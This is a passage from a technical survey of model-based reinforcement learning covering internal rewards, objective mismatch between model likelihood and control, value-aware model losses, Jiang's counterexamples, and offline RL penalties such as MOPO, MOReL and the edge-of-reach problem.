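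Like Talvitie after them, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argued in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a flawed planner may need a reward other than the true one. They separated two roles that a reward function usually combines. The designer's reward measures success, and an internal reward guides the agent's choices. They searched for the internal reward that led the agent to collect the most of the designer's reward.

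Most of the experiments take place in a small grid where an agent looks for worms. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten, and a new worm then appears elsewhere. In the "Dark Room" version, the agent's location sensor gives the same reading in the two middle cells, so its dynamics model is misspecified. An agent that plans with the designer's reward keeps entering the dark room and leaving on the side it came in, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side. It eats about 14 worms per 1,000 steps.

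The best internal reward combines the reward for worms with a large penalty where the model has recently predicted badly and a small bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. With this reward, the agent takes a path around the dark room and eats about 90 worms per 1,000 steps, almost as many as the best agent that avoids the room. In another grid, where a fan pushes the agent back in a way its model cannot represent, the internal reward raises this rate from 34 to 81. A reward tuned for either grid also works well in the other.

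An agent given the true reward can even do worse than one that moves at random. When Sorg and colleagues hid the worm until the agent stood on the same cell, the agent with the true reward ate fewer than one worm per 100,000 steps, while a randomly moving agent ate about 600. With an internal reward for actions it had not taken recently, the agent ate about 7,450. An agent that tracked the worm's possible locations ate about 11,530.

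These benefits depend on the agent's limits. In a version where the agent could see the worm but plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, the internal reward helped at intermediate depths and stopped helping at a depth of eight, where the agent could plan far enough to reach any worm. This matches Talvitie's view that reward and dynamics become separate problems once the dynamics model is accurate.

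In the Dark Room, the internal reward keeps the agent away from places where the model is wrong. In Shooter, a penalty for model error would discourage the right behaviour, because the agent has to hit targets and the model predicts hits incorrectly. Talvitie's reward model instead assigns the correct reward even when the predicted state is wrong.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis found their rewards by running many agents in the environment and comparing the results. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) replaced this search with a method that adjusts the reward during the agent's lifetime. Without comparing policies, Talvitie's regression can train on any rollout with a real reward, even if it is unclear how the policy should change.

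### Limits of the repair

The evidence for Talvitie's method comes from one small game and a linear reward model. The theorem does not depend on the type of model, but it assumes that some reward model in the class has low error. It does not establish how often that assumption holds in larger problems.

Data collection is also difficult, because the algorithm still needs resets and random actions in the real environment. The reward examples are easier to get, since an agent can make them from a recording of states, actions and rewards. It starts the model from a recorded state, feeds it the recorded actions and pairs the model's states with the recorded rewards. The guarantee no longer holds, however, because the recordings may not cover the starting points and random actions that the planner will use.

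The learned rewards also depend on a particular dynamics model. If an engineer widens the model's view or replaces the model, malformed explosions may give way to other impossible images, for which the old reward model has no reliable values. Even during training, each batch of reward examples comes from the previous round's dynamics model, which the agent updates before it plans again. Talvitie's algorithm deals with this by retraining the reward model in every round, so the problem is worst when that retraining stops but the dynamics model continues to change.

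Retraining the reward function may take fairly little data. In an artificial control task, *On Training in Imagination* (2026) found that ten times as much data reduced the reward error by a factor of about 9 but the dynamics error by a factor of only about 1.3. However, it measured both errors on real transitions, and rewards may be harder to learn for states late in a flawed rollout.

Rare rewards pose a more basic problem. If the agent never hits a target, the data contain no malformed explosion with a reward of 20, and the reward model learns only that each shot reduces the reward by one point. In Shooter, the exploration distribution supplied plenty of hits. Talvitie acknowledges that when rewards are sparse, reward sequences may be much harder to predict than state sequences. Training the dynamics model separately helps somewhat, since it can improve before the agent finds any reward,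 but the reward model still requires examples.

Training the reward function on the model's own states can do harm in a random environment. Suppose the coin in Talvitie's earlier example gives a reward of 1 on each step it shows heads and 0 on each step it shows tails. Even with a perfect model, the reward examples from parallel rollouts give heads and tails the same average reward of 0.5, so training on them makes a correct reward function less accurate. Talvitie replies, as for dynamics training, that much of what looks random is only complex.

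### Neural networks and later world models

*Perception into Imagination* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a closely related method with neural networks, although it does not cite Talvitie. Its agent builds on DreamerV3, which trains a policy inside a learned world model. The agent searches mazes for a sequence of targets and has to remember where it saw them.

For the additional reward training, the agent starts its world model from a recorded situation and runs it for up to 15 steps on the recorded actions, without giving it any new images. The agent then trains the reward model to predict the recorded rewards from the states the world model produces. This training changes only the reward model and needs no resets. The agent also continues its ordinary reward training.

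The table gives the average return at the end of training. All three agents use a memory of target positions, updated as they move in the model, to choose actions and estimate values. Only the agent in the last column also gives this memory to the reward model.

| Task | Ordinary reward training | With training on model rollouts | With rollout training and memory for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
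| Memory Maze, 9×9 | 19.12 | 19.69 | 25.20 |
| Memory Maze, 13×13 | 23.37 | 18.98 | 30.37 |
| MiniWorld, 9×9 | 18.09 | 20.83 | 21.83 |

Rollout training alone helped in MiniWorld by 2.74 points (95 per cent interval 1.16 to 4.33). It made no clear difference in the smaller Memory Maze and lowered the return in the larger one by 4.39 points (interval 0.61 to 8.16). The larger maze had only six training runs per agent, compared with twelve in the other tasks, and Li and colleagues did not adjust these secondary comparisons for multiple testing. Even so, the results do not support the idea that training on model rollouts reliably improves a reward model.

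The last column suggests that this happens because the model's state can lack any sign that the agent has reached a target outside its view, so the reward model can only learn an average over arrivals and non-arrivals. The memory supplies that information, and the return in the larger maze rose by 11.39 points when the reward model received it. However, Li and colleagues did not test the memory input without rollout training, so the experiment cannot show whether both are needed. The information also has to be current. When the memory stayed frozen during the model's rollouts, giving it to the reward model reduced the return in MiniWorld from 18.52 to 3.37, despite the rollout training.

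A rollout's errors can also be hard to detect when its states resemble the training data. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that rollouts from the type of world model that Dreamer uses can move towards states that are well represented in that data, even when the real environment goes elsewhere. If those states earn high rewards, the model predicts returns that are too high. Training the reward model on such rollouts would expose the difference from the real rewards but could not fully correct it, because the same state would appear with a high reward when the prediction was right and a low one when it was wrong, as with the intact target after a hit.

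Some recent systems still use ordinary reward learning. *Dream to Remember* (2026) describes a robot system that trains a classifier on states from demonstrations to recognise when a task is complete. The system then freezes the classifier and uses it to provide rewards for imagined rollouts, so the classifier is never trained on states produced by the model's errors.

*HaWMPO* (2026) also trains robot policies inside a world model, but it adjusts the reward model's output. A separate model estimates how badly each short stretch of the rollout is hallucinated, and the system multiplies the reward by $1-\alpha H$, where $H$ is that estimate and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. This can shrink a reward for a success that never happened. It would not help in Shooter, because the correct reward function gives the malformed explosion 0 points, and multiplying 0 by the correction doesn't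 change it.

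## CartPole: equally accurate models with different returns

Talvitie kept the flawed dynamics model of Shooter and fitted the reward function to it. An engineer can also keep the reward function fixed and train the model so that its errors occur where they do little harm. Part of the argument for this approach comes from experiments with CartPole, a standard test in which the agent pushes a cart along a track to keep a hinged pole upright.

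### Likelihood and return

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that the usual recipe solves two separate problems. It fits the model's parameters $\theta$ to recorded transitions, and then it chooses actions with the fitted model:

$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log \hat P_\theta(s_i' \mid s_i,a_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+T}} \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i,a_i).$$

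The left-hand expression is the log-likelihood, which is high if the model gives the recorded next states a high probability. Only the right-hand expression includes the reward. Lambert and colleagues use the term *objective mismatch* for improving one quantity in the hope that another will improve with it.

To test how closely a model's predictive accuracy is related to its control performance, the researchers collected 1,000 models of CartPole and 2,400 of half cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They measured each model's log-likelihood on three kinds of data and its average return over ten trials. If better prediction always meant better control, the correlations between log-likelihood and return would be close to 1.

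| Data used to measure likelihood | CartPole | Half cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert behaviour | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Collected by the learning agent | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Spread over the whole state space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

The weak correlation in the bottom row is the least surprising, because a good controller never visits most of those states. But the correlation is also weak on the learning agent's own data. Measuring likelihood on whole trajectories instead of shuffled transitions raised the correlation slightly.

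The mismatch also affects when to stop training. With CartPole data from the whole state space, validation error was still falling slowly after 500 passes through the data, but the return had peaked much earlier. Choosing the model with the lowest validation error would therefore have given a worse controller.

### Altering a good model

Lambert and colleagues then looked for a model that predicts accurately but leads to poor control. They started with a CartPole model that had a log-likelihood of 4.827 and a return of 176, close to the maximum of about 180. They changed only its last layer, which holds about 1 per cent of the parameters, using an optimiser that tries many variations and keeps the best. They set the optimiser to lower the return, with a large penalty if the likelihood dropped.

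The return fell to an average of 98 over five trials, while the likelihood rose slightly. Along an expert's trajectory, the planned controls looked much the same for both models except for a peak at step 25.

This result comes from one model, produced by a deliberate search for failure. It shows that a validation score can't rule out such a model, but not how often ordinary training produces one. The scatter among the 1,000 ordinary CartPole models suggests that milder versions of the problem are common.

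### Where an error costs something

The identity behind the simulation lemma explains how this can happen. The error in a policy's value is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average of

$$\sum_{s'}\big[\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big]\,\hat V(s')$$

over the states and actions that the policy meets. Likelihood training tries to shrink the bracket and ignores $\hat V$. Since both sets of probabilities sum to 1, only differences in value between the possible next states matter. If the model moves probability from one state to another of equal value, the sum does not change.

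In one situation in a simplified CartPole, the pole is safely upright, and the cart rolls left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. In another, the pole is tilting, and a hard push saves it with probability 0.8 and fails with probability 0.2. The model predicts 0.7 and 0.3 in both situations, so its L1 error is 0.2 in each, and its expected log-likelihood is also the same.

Suppose the agent earns 1 point for every step with the pole upright, the pole stays up or down from then on, and the model makes no later errors. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an upright pole is worth 10 and a fallen one 0. If the agent instead earned 1 point for every step with the cart on the left half of the track, and the cart stayed in the same half, the left half would be worth 10 and the right half 0. The table gives the size of the resulting value errors. Each nonzero error is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 10$.

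| Situation with the wrong prediction | Reward for balance | Reward for position |
|---|---|---|
| Cart rolls left or right | 0 | 0.9 |
| Pole recovers or falls | 0.9 | 0 |

The prediction error is the same in all four cells, but its effect on the estimated value depends on the reward function. The error can also change which action the agent chooses. Suppose a gentler push saves the pole with probability 0.75, and the model predicts this correctly. Under the reward for balance, the true value is 7.2 for the hard push and 6.75 for the gentle one, but the model's estimate for the hard push is only 6.3. The agent therefore chooses the gentle push, and its expected return is 0.45 lower than it would have been with the hard push.

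### Giving more weight to useful data

Lambert and colleagues' own remedy is to make the model more accurate near good behaviour. They sampled 25 million transitions evenly from CartPole's state and action space and measured the distance $d^*$ from each one to an expert's trajectory. In training, they multiplied each transition's loss by

$$\omega = c\,e^{-d^*},$$

so that errors near the trajectory counted most.

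This improved control when the model had few training examples. With larger training sets (up to 2,500 transitions), the results varied more. Restricting the data to states very close to the expert's trajectory made control worse, because the planner's random sampling takes the cart slightly off course and the model had not learned what happens there. Ross and Bagnell's helicopter needed data from its own flights for a similar reason.

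The remedy also requires a good trajectory before the agent has learned to produce one. Rewards are easier to obtain and could serve as weights instead, but Lambert and colleagues argue that this would concentrate the model's accuracy near the goal and neglect the path leading there.

### Value-aware model learning

Weighting by distance treats all errors in a given state alike, although the cart's direction and the pole's fall can matter very differently. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, put the value function into the training loss instead. If $\mathcal F$ is the set of value functions that the planner might use, and $\nu$ the distribution of the training data, the model minimises

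$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\nu}\;\sup_{V\in\mathcal F}\;\Big|\sum_{s'}\big[\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big]V(s')\Big|^2 .$$

This is the sum from the identity, squared and evaluated for the least favourable value function. If $\mathcal F$ contains every function whose slope is at most 1, the expression inside the square becomes the Wasserstein distance that Asadi and colleagues use.

A small likelihood error also keeps this loss small, so likelihood training is sound in principle, but it can waste model capacity. *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (Farahmand, 2018) gives an extreme case in which every function in $\mathcal F$ is constant, so the value-aware loss is zero however wrong the model is. With a model class that can't fit everything, likelihood training would still use capacity on differences that never affect a decision.

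The search for the least favourable function can be hard, so Farahmand's iterative version uses the planner's current estimate $\hat V_k$:

$$\min_{\hat P}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\nu}\;\Big|\sum_{s'}\big[\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big]\hat V_k(s')\Big|^2 .$$

The planner starts with the immediate reward as its value estimate. For the next estimate, the model only has to correctly predict the expected reward one step later. The agent then updates the values, refits the model to them and repeats. In the simplified CartPole with a reward for balance, the loss would eventually be 0 for misjudging how the cart rolls and $(0.1\times 10)^2 = 1$ for misjudging the fall.

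### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask which models a planner could use interchangeably. A planner typically improves a value estimate $v$ by replacing it with the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This replacement is a Bellman update, written $\mathcal T_\pi v$ for a policy $\pi$, or $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v$ when it uses the model. A model is *value equivalent* to the environment for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$ if all these updates agree. The training loss adds up the disagreements:

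$$\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_{v\in\mathcal V}\big\|\mathcal T_\pi v-\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v\big\| .$$

Each additional policy or function can rule out some models, until only the true one remains. With 10 states, 2 actions and a known reward function, a full table of transition probabilities has 180 free numbers. By Grimm and colleagues' bound, matching five independent value functions for both actions leaves at most 100 of them free, and matching ten leaves none.

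They also prove that the model with the highest likelihood may not be value equivalent, even when the class contains a model that is. In their experiments, they trained both kinds of model on data from random actions and restricted the models' capacity. Value-equivalent training led to better policies in two small grid tasks, especially under the tightest restrictions, and mostly did better in CartPole with neural networks.

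Neither method can produce a good model if the model class does not contain one. In narrow-view Shooter, the bullet lies outside the model's input, so a different training loss would not remove the obstacle while the strict reward function is held fixed.

### Training only on rewards and values

Grimm and colleagues interpret several systems as applications of value equivalence. The Predictron predicts returns in a process where no agent chooses actions. MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, predicts the consequences of action sequences. The states in its model don't have to resemble screens or board positions, as long as they lead to correct predictions of reward, value and good moves.

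Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, write the value part of this training as

$$\Big|\hat V(z_m)-\big(r_m+\gamma r_{m+1}+\dots+\gamma^{b-1}r_{m+b-1}+\gamma^b V_{\text{tar}}(s_{m+b})\big)\Big|^2 .$$

Here $z_m$ is the model's state after $m$ steps, the rewards and $s_{m+b}$ come from the real trajectory, and $V_{\text{tar}}$ is a separate copy of the value estimate. With $b=0$ and one sample from the model, the formula becomes a sampled version of Farahmand's iterative loss.

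Jiang analyses a simplified loss that uses only rewards and assumes a known reward function $R$:

$$\sum_t \big(r_t-R(z_t,a_t)\big)^2 .$$

This is Talvitie's hallucinated reward error, apart from the square and the discounting. Talvitie reduces it by changing the reward function, while this method changes the dynamics model. MuZero learns the reward function and the dynamics model together, so it avoids the problem in narrow-view Shooter but doesn't keep the reward function fixed.

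### Jiang's counterexamples

When the environment is random, the reward loss can be lower for a wrong model than for the correct one. In Jiang's first example, the agent moves to state A or C with equal probability, whatever it does. In A, going left earns 1 and going right earns 0, and in C the rewards are reversed. A wrong model always predicts a third state, B, where both actions earn ½.

With random actions, the wrong model always predicts a reward of ½ and is always off by ½, so its expected squared error is ¼. The true model samples A or C independently of what happened, so it predicts the wrong reward half the time and its expected squared error is ½. Training therefore favours the wrong model, even with unlimited data. That model assigns a value of ½ to the policy "left in A, right in C", which actually earns 1. Talvitie's method has the same problem with the coin.

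Jiang's second example has no randomness. The agent chooses left or right $H$ times, and only the last choice affects the real reward, which is 1 for left and 0 for right. The real state never records an earlier move to the right, while the wrong model's state records every move. The model's rewards are the same as the real ones, except that going right every time earns 100.

Random play produces that sequence with probability $(1/2)^H$. For $H=20$, this is about one in a million, so a dataset of 10,000 trajectories has about a 1 per cent chance of containing it. The two models predict identical rewards for every other sequence. A planner using the wrong model would go right every time, with a predicted return of 100 and an actual return of 0. Both models can share one reward function, since the state that earns 100 is unreachable in the correct model.

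Likelihood training on states would expose this model quickly, because its predicted state is wrong as soon as the agent moves right. A loss on rewards alone does not penalize wrong states if they have produced the correct rewards so far. Jiang suggests requiring that the data cover the states a policy visits in the model, which the agent can check. The plan to always move right would fail this test.

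Jiang also disputes the belief that model-based learning inherently suffers more from compounding errors than model-free learning. Under the identity, a one-step L1 error grows at most in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$ relative to the largest possible value. He considers this the best one can hope for in general from one-step data. For planning, popular model-free methods often have a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, while a model-based method keeps the factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The factor is squared in the simulation lemma because the largest possible value contains another $1/(1-\gamma)$.

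But the theory needs a small L1 error, which the distance losses common in deep learning do not guarantee. For those losses, Jiang relies on a smooth value function, in which similar states have similar values. Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that value functions are usually this smooth. A small disturbance to a robot's leg can make it fall and lose many future rewards, and the same is true of a pole near its tipping point. They add that the steepness of the value function can itself grow with $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a bound that looks linear in $1/(1-\gamma)$ may contain a second such factor.

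### Random models and rare rewards

Voelcker and colleagues trace the problem with stochastic models to a term in the loss, the variance of the model's predicted values, which appears when training compares one sample from the model with one from the environment. Minimising this term favours models that vary too little. To correct this, they draw at least two samples from the model, estimate the variance and subtract it from the loss.

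In Jiang's first example, a similar correction would leave both models tied at ¼, because under random actions B is worth as much as the average of A and C. A loss based on the best policy's values could distinguish the models, because A and C are then worth 1 and B is still worth ½. Value-aware training therefore depends on the agent's current value function.

Voelcker and colleagues tested the correction on seven simulated control tasks with a humanoid and a dog. It clearly improved MuZero-style training on the humanoid tasks and made less difference on the dog tasks. They also proved that, under continuity conditions, a model that predicts a single next state can give the right expected values in a random environment. This supports the common practice of using such models, which have no variance to correct.

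Rare rewards cause a more basic difficulty because the agent's value estimate may be the same for every state until it finds its first reward. In that case, as Farahmand's example shows, every model has zero value-aware loss. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) lists sparse rewards among the sources of objective mismatch. Many recent systems therefore add a loss for predicting a compressed form of the next state, so the model can learn before the value estimates become informative. In Voelcker and colleagues' humanoid tasks, the iterative value-aware loss achieved more than trivial performance only with this addition.

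*Optimistic World Models* (2026) encourages exploration by adding a term to the model's training likelihood that favours models with high predicted returns, so the agent tries actions that might lead to high returns. This deliberately creates the optimistic errors that Ross and Bagnell warn about, and relies on new experience to correct them. In small environments, the method provably converges to an optimal policy if the term's weight shrinks to zero slowly enough. The neural-network version does not yet have such a proof.

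### Changing the task

A model that omits details irrelevant to the current reward function may be useless for a different one. In the simplified CartPole, a model trained for balance need not learn which way the cart rolls, but predicting the wrong direction would lead to bad plans if the reward depended on the cart's position.

Wang and colleagues measured this effect in their gridworld with a key and a door. They added noise to one model's predictions of a colour and to another model's predictions of an irrelevant blinking bit. Planning with either model reached the goal in 97 per cent of episodes. In a second task, the colour determined which of two goals was safe, and the success rate with the noisy-colour model fell to 82 per cent. The success rate with the other model stayed at 97 per cent, although that model's total prediction error was slightly higher.

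A model trained to maximise likelihood on data from one task may not work for another. Lambert and colleagues trained CartPole models with the cart's target at the centre of the track, then moved the target. Control got worse the further they moved it, because the agent had collected most of its data near the centre.

Wang and colleagues also compared 55 models and found that total prediction error had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with planning success. Error in the details that matter for the task had a correlation of −0.84. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) makes the related criticism that current practice repeats the objective mismatch by judging world models mainly by the visual quality of their predictions.

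Most of Wang and colleagues' 55 models were the true dynamics with added noise. Among the seven learned models, neither measure reliably ranked planning success. A good measure of error can also be a poor training objective. Giving the relevant details more weight in training reduced success from 75 to 35 per cent, and dropping the irrelevant details altogether reduced it to 4 per cent. The model trained without the irrelevant details had the lowest error of all on the relevant details in the test rollouts, but its own rollouts drifted away from the states it had trained on.

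Value-aware losses differ from this crude weighting but have also had practical problems. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that earlier versions performed poorly with deep networks. Its alternative rescales the ordinary squared prediction error using the slope of the current value function, so an error counts more where a small change in the state changes the value sharply.

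## Offline control: lowering the reward where the model may be wrong

An agent that keeps acting in the environment can find out that its model was too optimistic. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed set of recorded transitions, perhaps because trying half-trained policies on patients or in traffic would be too dangerous. Data aggregation is then impossible, so errors that the planner exploits go uncorrected. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) compares agents that train their policies entirely inside a learned model. In a toy environment, only the agent that collected its own data solved the task.

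The usual fix for offline agents is to subtract a penalty from the reward at each step. The penalty depends on how wrong the model might be at that step, so the planner favors plans the model can predict well.

### A penalty for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, derive a guarantee for this approach. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the real return of a policy $\pi$ and $\hat\eta(\pi)$ its return in the model, both under the same reward function $r$. Then

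$$\hat\eta(\pi)-\eta(\pi)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,G(s_t,a_t),\qquad G(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\big[\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big]V(s'),$$

where the states $s_t$ come from rollouts in the model and $V$ is the policy's real value. Jiang's identity has the same form but takes the states from the environment and the values from the model. The version here suits an offline agent, which can produce as many model rollouts as it likes but can't visit the real states.

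The agent can't compute $G$, because it doesn't know the real values or transition probabilities. It can bound $G$, however. As in the simulation lemma, if rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, misplacing a share $d$ of the probability makes $G$ at most $c\,d$ in size, where $c = R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose the agent has an error estimate $u(s,a)$ that is never smaller than $d$. It then plans with the reward

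$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),\qquad \lambda=\gamma c.$$

At every step, the penalty subtracts at least as much from the reward as the model's error could have added to the return. The penalised return in the model is therefore a lower bound on the real return for every policy.

In an invented example, a robot can deliver a parcel over a bridge or by road. On the next step, it earns 10 if it crossed the bridge, 0 if the bridge collapsed, and 6 if it took the road, and then the episode ends. The recordings contain many trips by road but hardly any over the bridge. The model predicts that the bridge holds with probability 0.9, but the real probability is 0.3. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and no value above 10, $\lambda$ is 9. The model's prediction for the bridge is off by 0.6, and the agent cautiously estimates this error as 0.7.

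| Route | Real return | Return in the model | Penalty | Penalised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 2.7 | 8.1 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| Road | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0 | 5.4 |

With the penalty, the robot takes the road instead of the bridge. In both rows, the penalised return is no higher than the real return.

Caution can also lose reward. If the bridge really held with probability 0.9, the scarce data would justify the same estimate of 0.7, and the robot would give up 2.7 points by taking the road. Yu and colleagues limit this loss by showing that the learned policy's real return is at least that of any other policy minus twice that other policy's total penalty in the model. The agent should therefore do about as well as the policy that collected the data, since the model is usually accurate in the situations that policy encountered.

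The reward function affects $\lambda$ only through the largest possible value, so the penalty doesn't distinguish harmless errors from costly ones. In the simplified CartPole with a reward for balance, misjudging the cart's roll is harmless, while misjudging the pole's fall is costly.

The guarantee also requires a $u$ that nobody has in practice. Yu and colleagues train several neural networks, each of which predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state, and use the largest standard deviation as $u$. They acknowledge that this has no theoretical guarantee and tune $\lambda$ instead of calculating it. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods of this type usually use *ensemble disagreement*, which is how much the predictions of separately trained networks differ.

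### A halt state

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cutoff instead of a gradual penalty. A state and action count as "known" if the agent can guarantee that the model misplaces at most a share $\alpha$ of the next-state probability. Any other combination leads to HALT, an added state that the agent can never leave and where the reward is $-\kappa$ at every step. The reward function stays the same everywhere else. With $\kappa = 10$, taking the bridge would have a return of −90 in this pessimistic model.

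Yu and colleagues see their softer penalty as an advantage because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. In MOReL, one such action ends the plan.

For rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ and $\kappa = R_{\max}$, a policy's value in the pessimistic model can exceed its real value by at most $2\gamma R_{\max}\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$, if the model has the right starting states. It can fall short by the same amount plus

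$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big],$$

where $T$ is the time at which the policy first takes an unknown action in the real environment. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this term is about $7R_{\max}$ for a policy that does so at step 10 and $0.1R_{\max}$ at step 50. MOReL can therefore miss a very good policy if that policy soon leaves the region the data cover.

In their experiments, Kidambi and colleagues trained four networks and treated a state-action pair as unknown if any two networks' predictions differed by more than a tuned threshold. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that their released code has no HALT state and that its reward function appears to be hard-coded.

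Both methods did well on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with MBPO, the same basic method without the penalty. MOPO scored higher on 11 of 12 datasets and averaged 37, compared with 24 for MBPO. On the twelfth, which mixes expert and weaker behaviour of a one-legged hopper, MOPO scored 24 and MBPO scored 56. Kidambi and colleagues reported an average of 64 for MOReL and 37 for MOPO, and later methods have since scored higher than both.

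### Reward that the model fails to show

A penalty can correct a model only where it predicts too much reward. Suppose the model predicts that the bridge always gives way, although it really holds with probability 0.8. The bridge's return is 0 in the model and 7.2 in reality, and any penalty makes the estimate less accurate. The robot takes the road and earns 5.4. The guarantee still holds, since the penalized estimate is at or below 0 and is therefore a lower bound on 7.2. In narrow-view Shooter, where a malformed explosion hides a hit, a penalty would likewise only make firing look worse.

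Ensemble disagreement might not detect the Shooter error. Networks disagree where the data are consistent with several predictions, but with the narrow view they would all learn much the same wrong prediction. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such errors *model inadequacy*. They remain however much data the agent has, because the model class is misspecified. In *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, Abbas, Sokota, Talvitie and colleagues (2020) argue that agents should look for inadequacy as well as for uncertainty about the model's parameters. They show that a network trained to predict the spread of its own errors can detect inadequacy that methods based on parameter uncertainty miss.

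### Planning for the worst model in a set

An older approach works with a whole set of possible models. A *robust Markov decision process* has the usual states, actions and rewards but an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal P$ of transition models in place of a single one. The planner looks for the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\; V_P^\pi .$$

*Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui, both from 2005, with showing how to solve this efficiently. The method requires a *rectangular* set, in which the worst case can combine any allowed prediction for one state and action with any allowed prediction for another. The planner can then find the worst case one step at a time. If the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, its robust value is

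$$V(s)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The minimum depends on $V$, and $V$ depends on the rewards, so the reward function determines which model in the set is worst. In the simplified CartPole, suppose the set allows any probability from 0.7 to 0.9 that the cart rolls left. If the left half of the track is worth 10 and the right half 0, the worst model is the one with probability 0.7. If the two values are swapped, it is the one with probability 0.9. If the reward depends only on balance, every model in the set gives the same value.

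MOPO's penalty is based on a cruder worst case, in which the model gave the misplaced probability to a state with the highest possible value when it belongs to one with the lowest. For a $u$ of 0.1 and values of up to 10, MOPO subtracts $0.9 \times 10 \times 0.1 = 0.9$ when the uncertainty is about which way the cart rolls, whereas a robust planner with the reward for balance subtracts nothing.

Robust planning can still be far too cautious. A robot may not know how slippery a floor is, but the friction is probably similar throughout the room. A rectangular set lets the friction vary independently from place to place, so the worst case is a floor that is slippery wherever slipping hurts the plan and rough wherever grip hurts it. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) criticises rectangular sets for this reason and proposes sets in which all transition probabilities depend on a few common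 factors.

Impossible states also remain a problem. If the uncertainty set for Shooter contained models that draw malformed explosions, the worst model under the strict reward function would draw a malformed explosion after every hit. A robust planner would then have no reason to fire.

### Failure with the true dynamics

If model error causes offline planning to fail, a perfect model should prevent the failure. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and keeping the rest of the procedure. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the reward penalty is zero.

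The table gives D4RL scores, averaged over six seeds, for MOBILE (the leading penalty method at the time) and RAVL (the remedy Sims and colleagues propose).

| Robot and data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
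| Half cheetah, medium and expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Half cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |

The half cheetah's performance dropped little or not at all on two of its three datasets, but on most of the other datasets the perfect model ruined the policy.

The failure comes from stopping the rollouts early. To keep errors from accumulating, these methods start each rollout from a recorded state and run it for only a few steps. Sims and colleagues used one or five steps in their own D4RL experiments. To account for later rewards, the agent learns a function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. It repeatedly moves this estimate towards

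$$r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

Suppose rollouts last two steps. State A is in the recordings, B is one step from it, and C is two steps from it and can't be reached sooner from any recorded state. The agent updates its estimate for A using B, and its estimate for B using C. No simulated transition starts in C, so nothing corrects the estimate there. If C is really worth 0 but the network estimates 50, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ and no other rewards, B's estimate becomes 45 and A's becomes 40.5. The policy now heads for C, where every rollout ends. Because the states share the network's parameters, raising the estimates for A and B can also raise the estimate for C, and the values can then grow without limit.

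Sims and colleagues call states like C *edge-of-reach* states. C is real and reachable, but its value is as unconstrained as the reward for an impossible image in Shooter.

They confirmed the mechanism on a two-dimensional plane where the next state is the current position plus the action. The agent trained on rollouts of 10 steps, although the full task lasted 30. Its performance improved at first, then collapsed as the values exploded, and the final policy moved toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the rewards. When they inserted the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 per cent of the states used in training, the agent learned the task.

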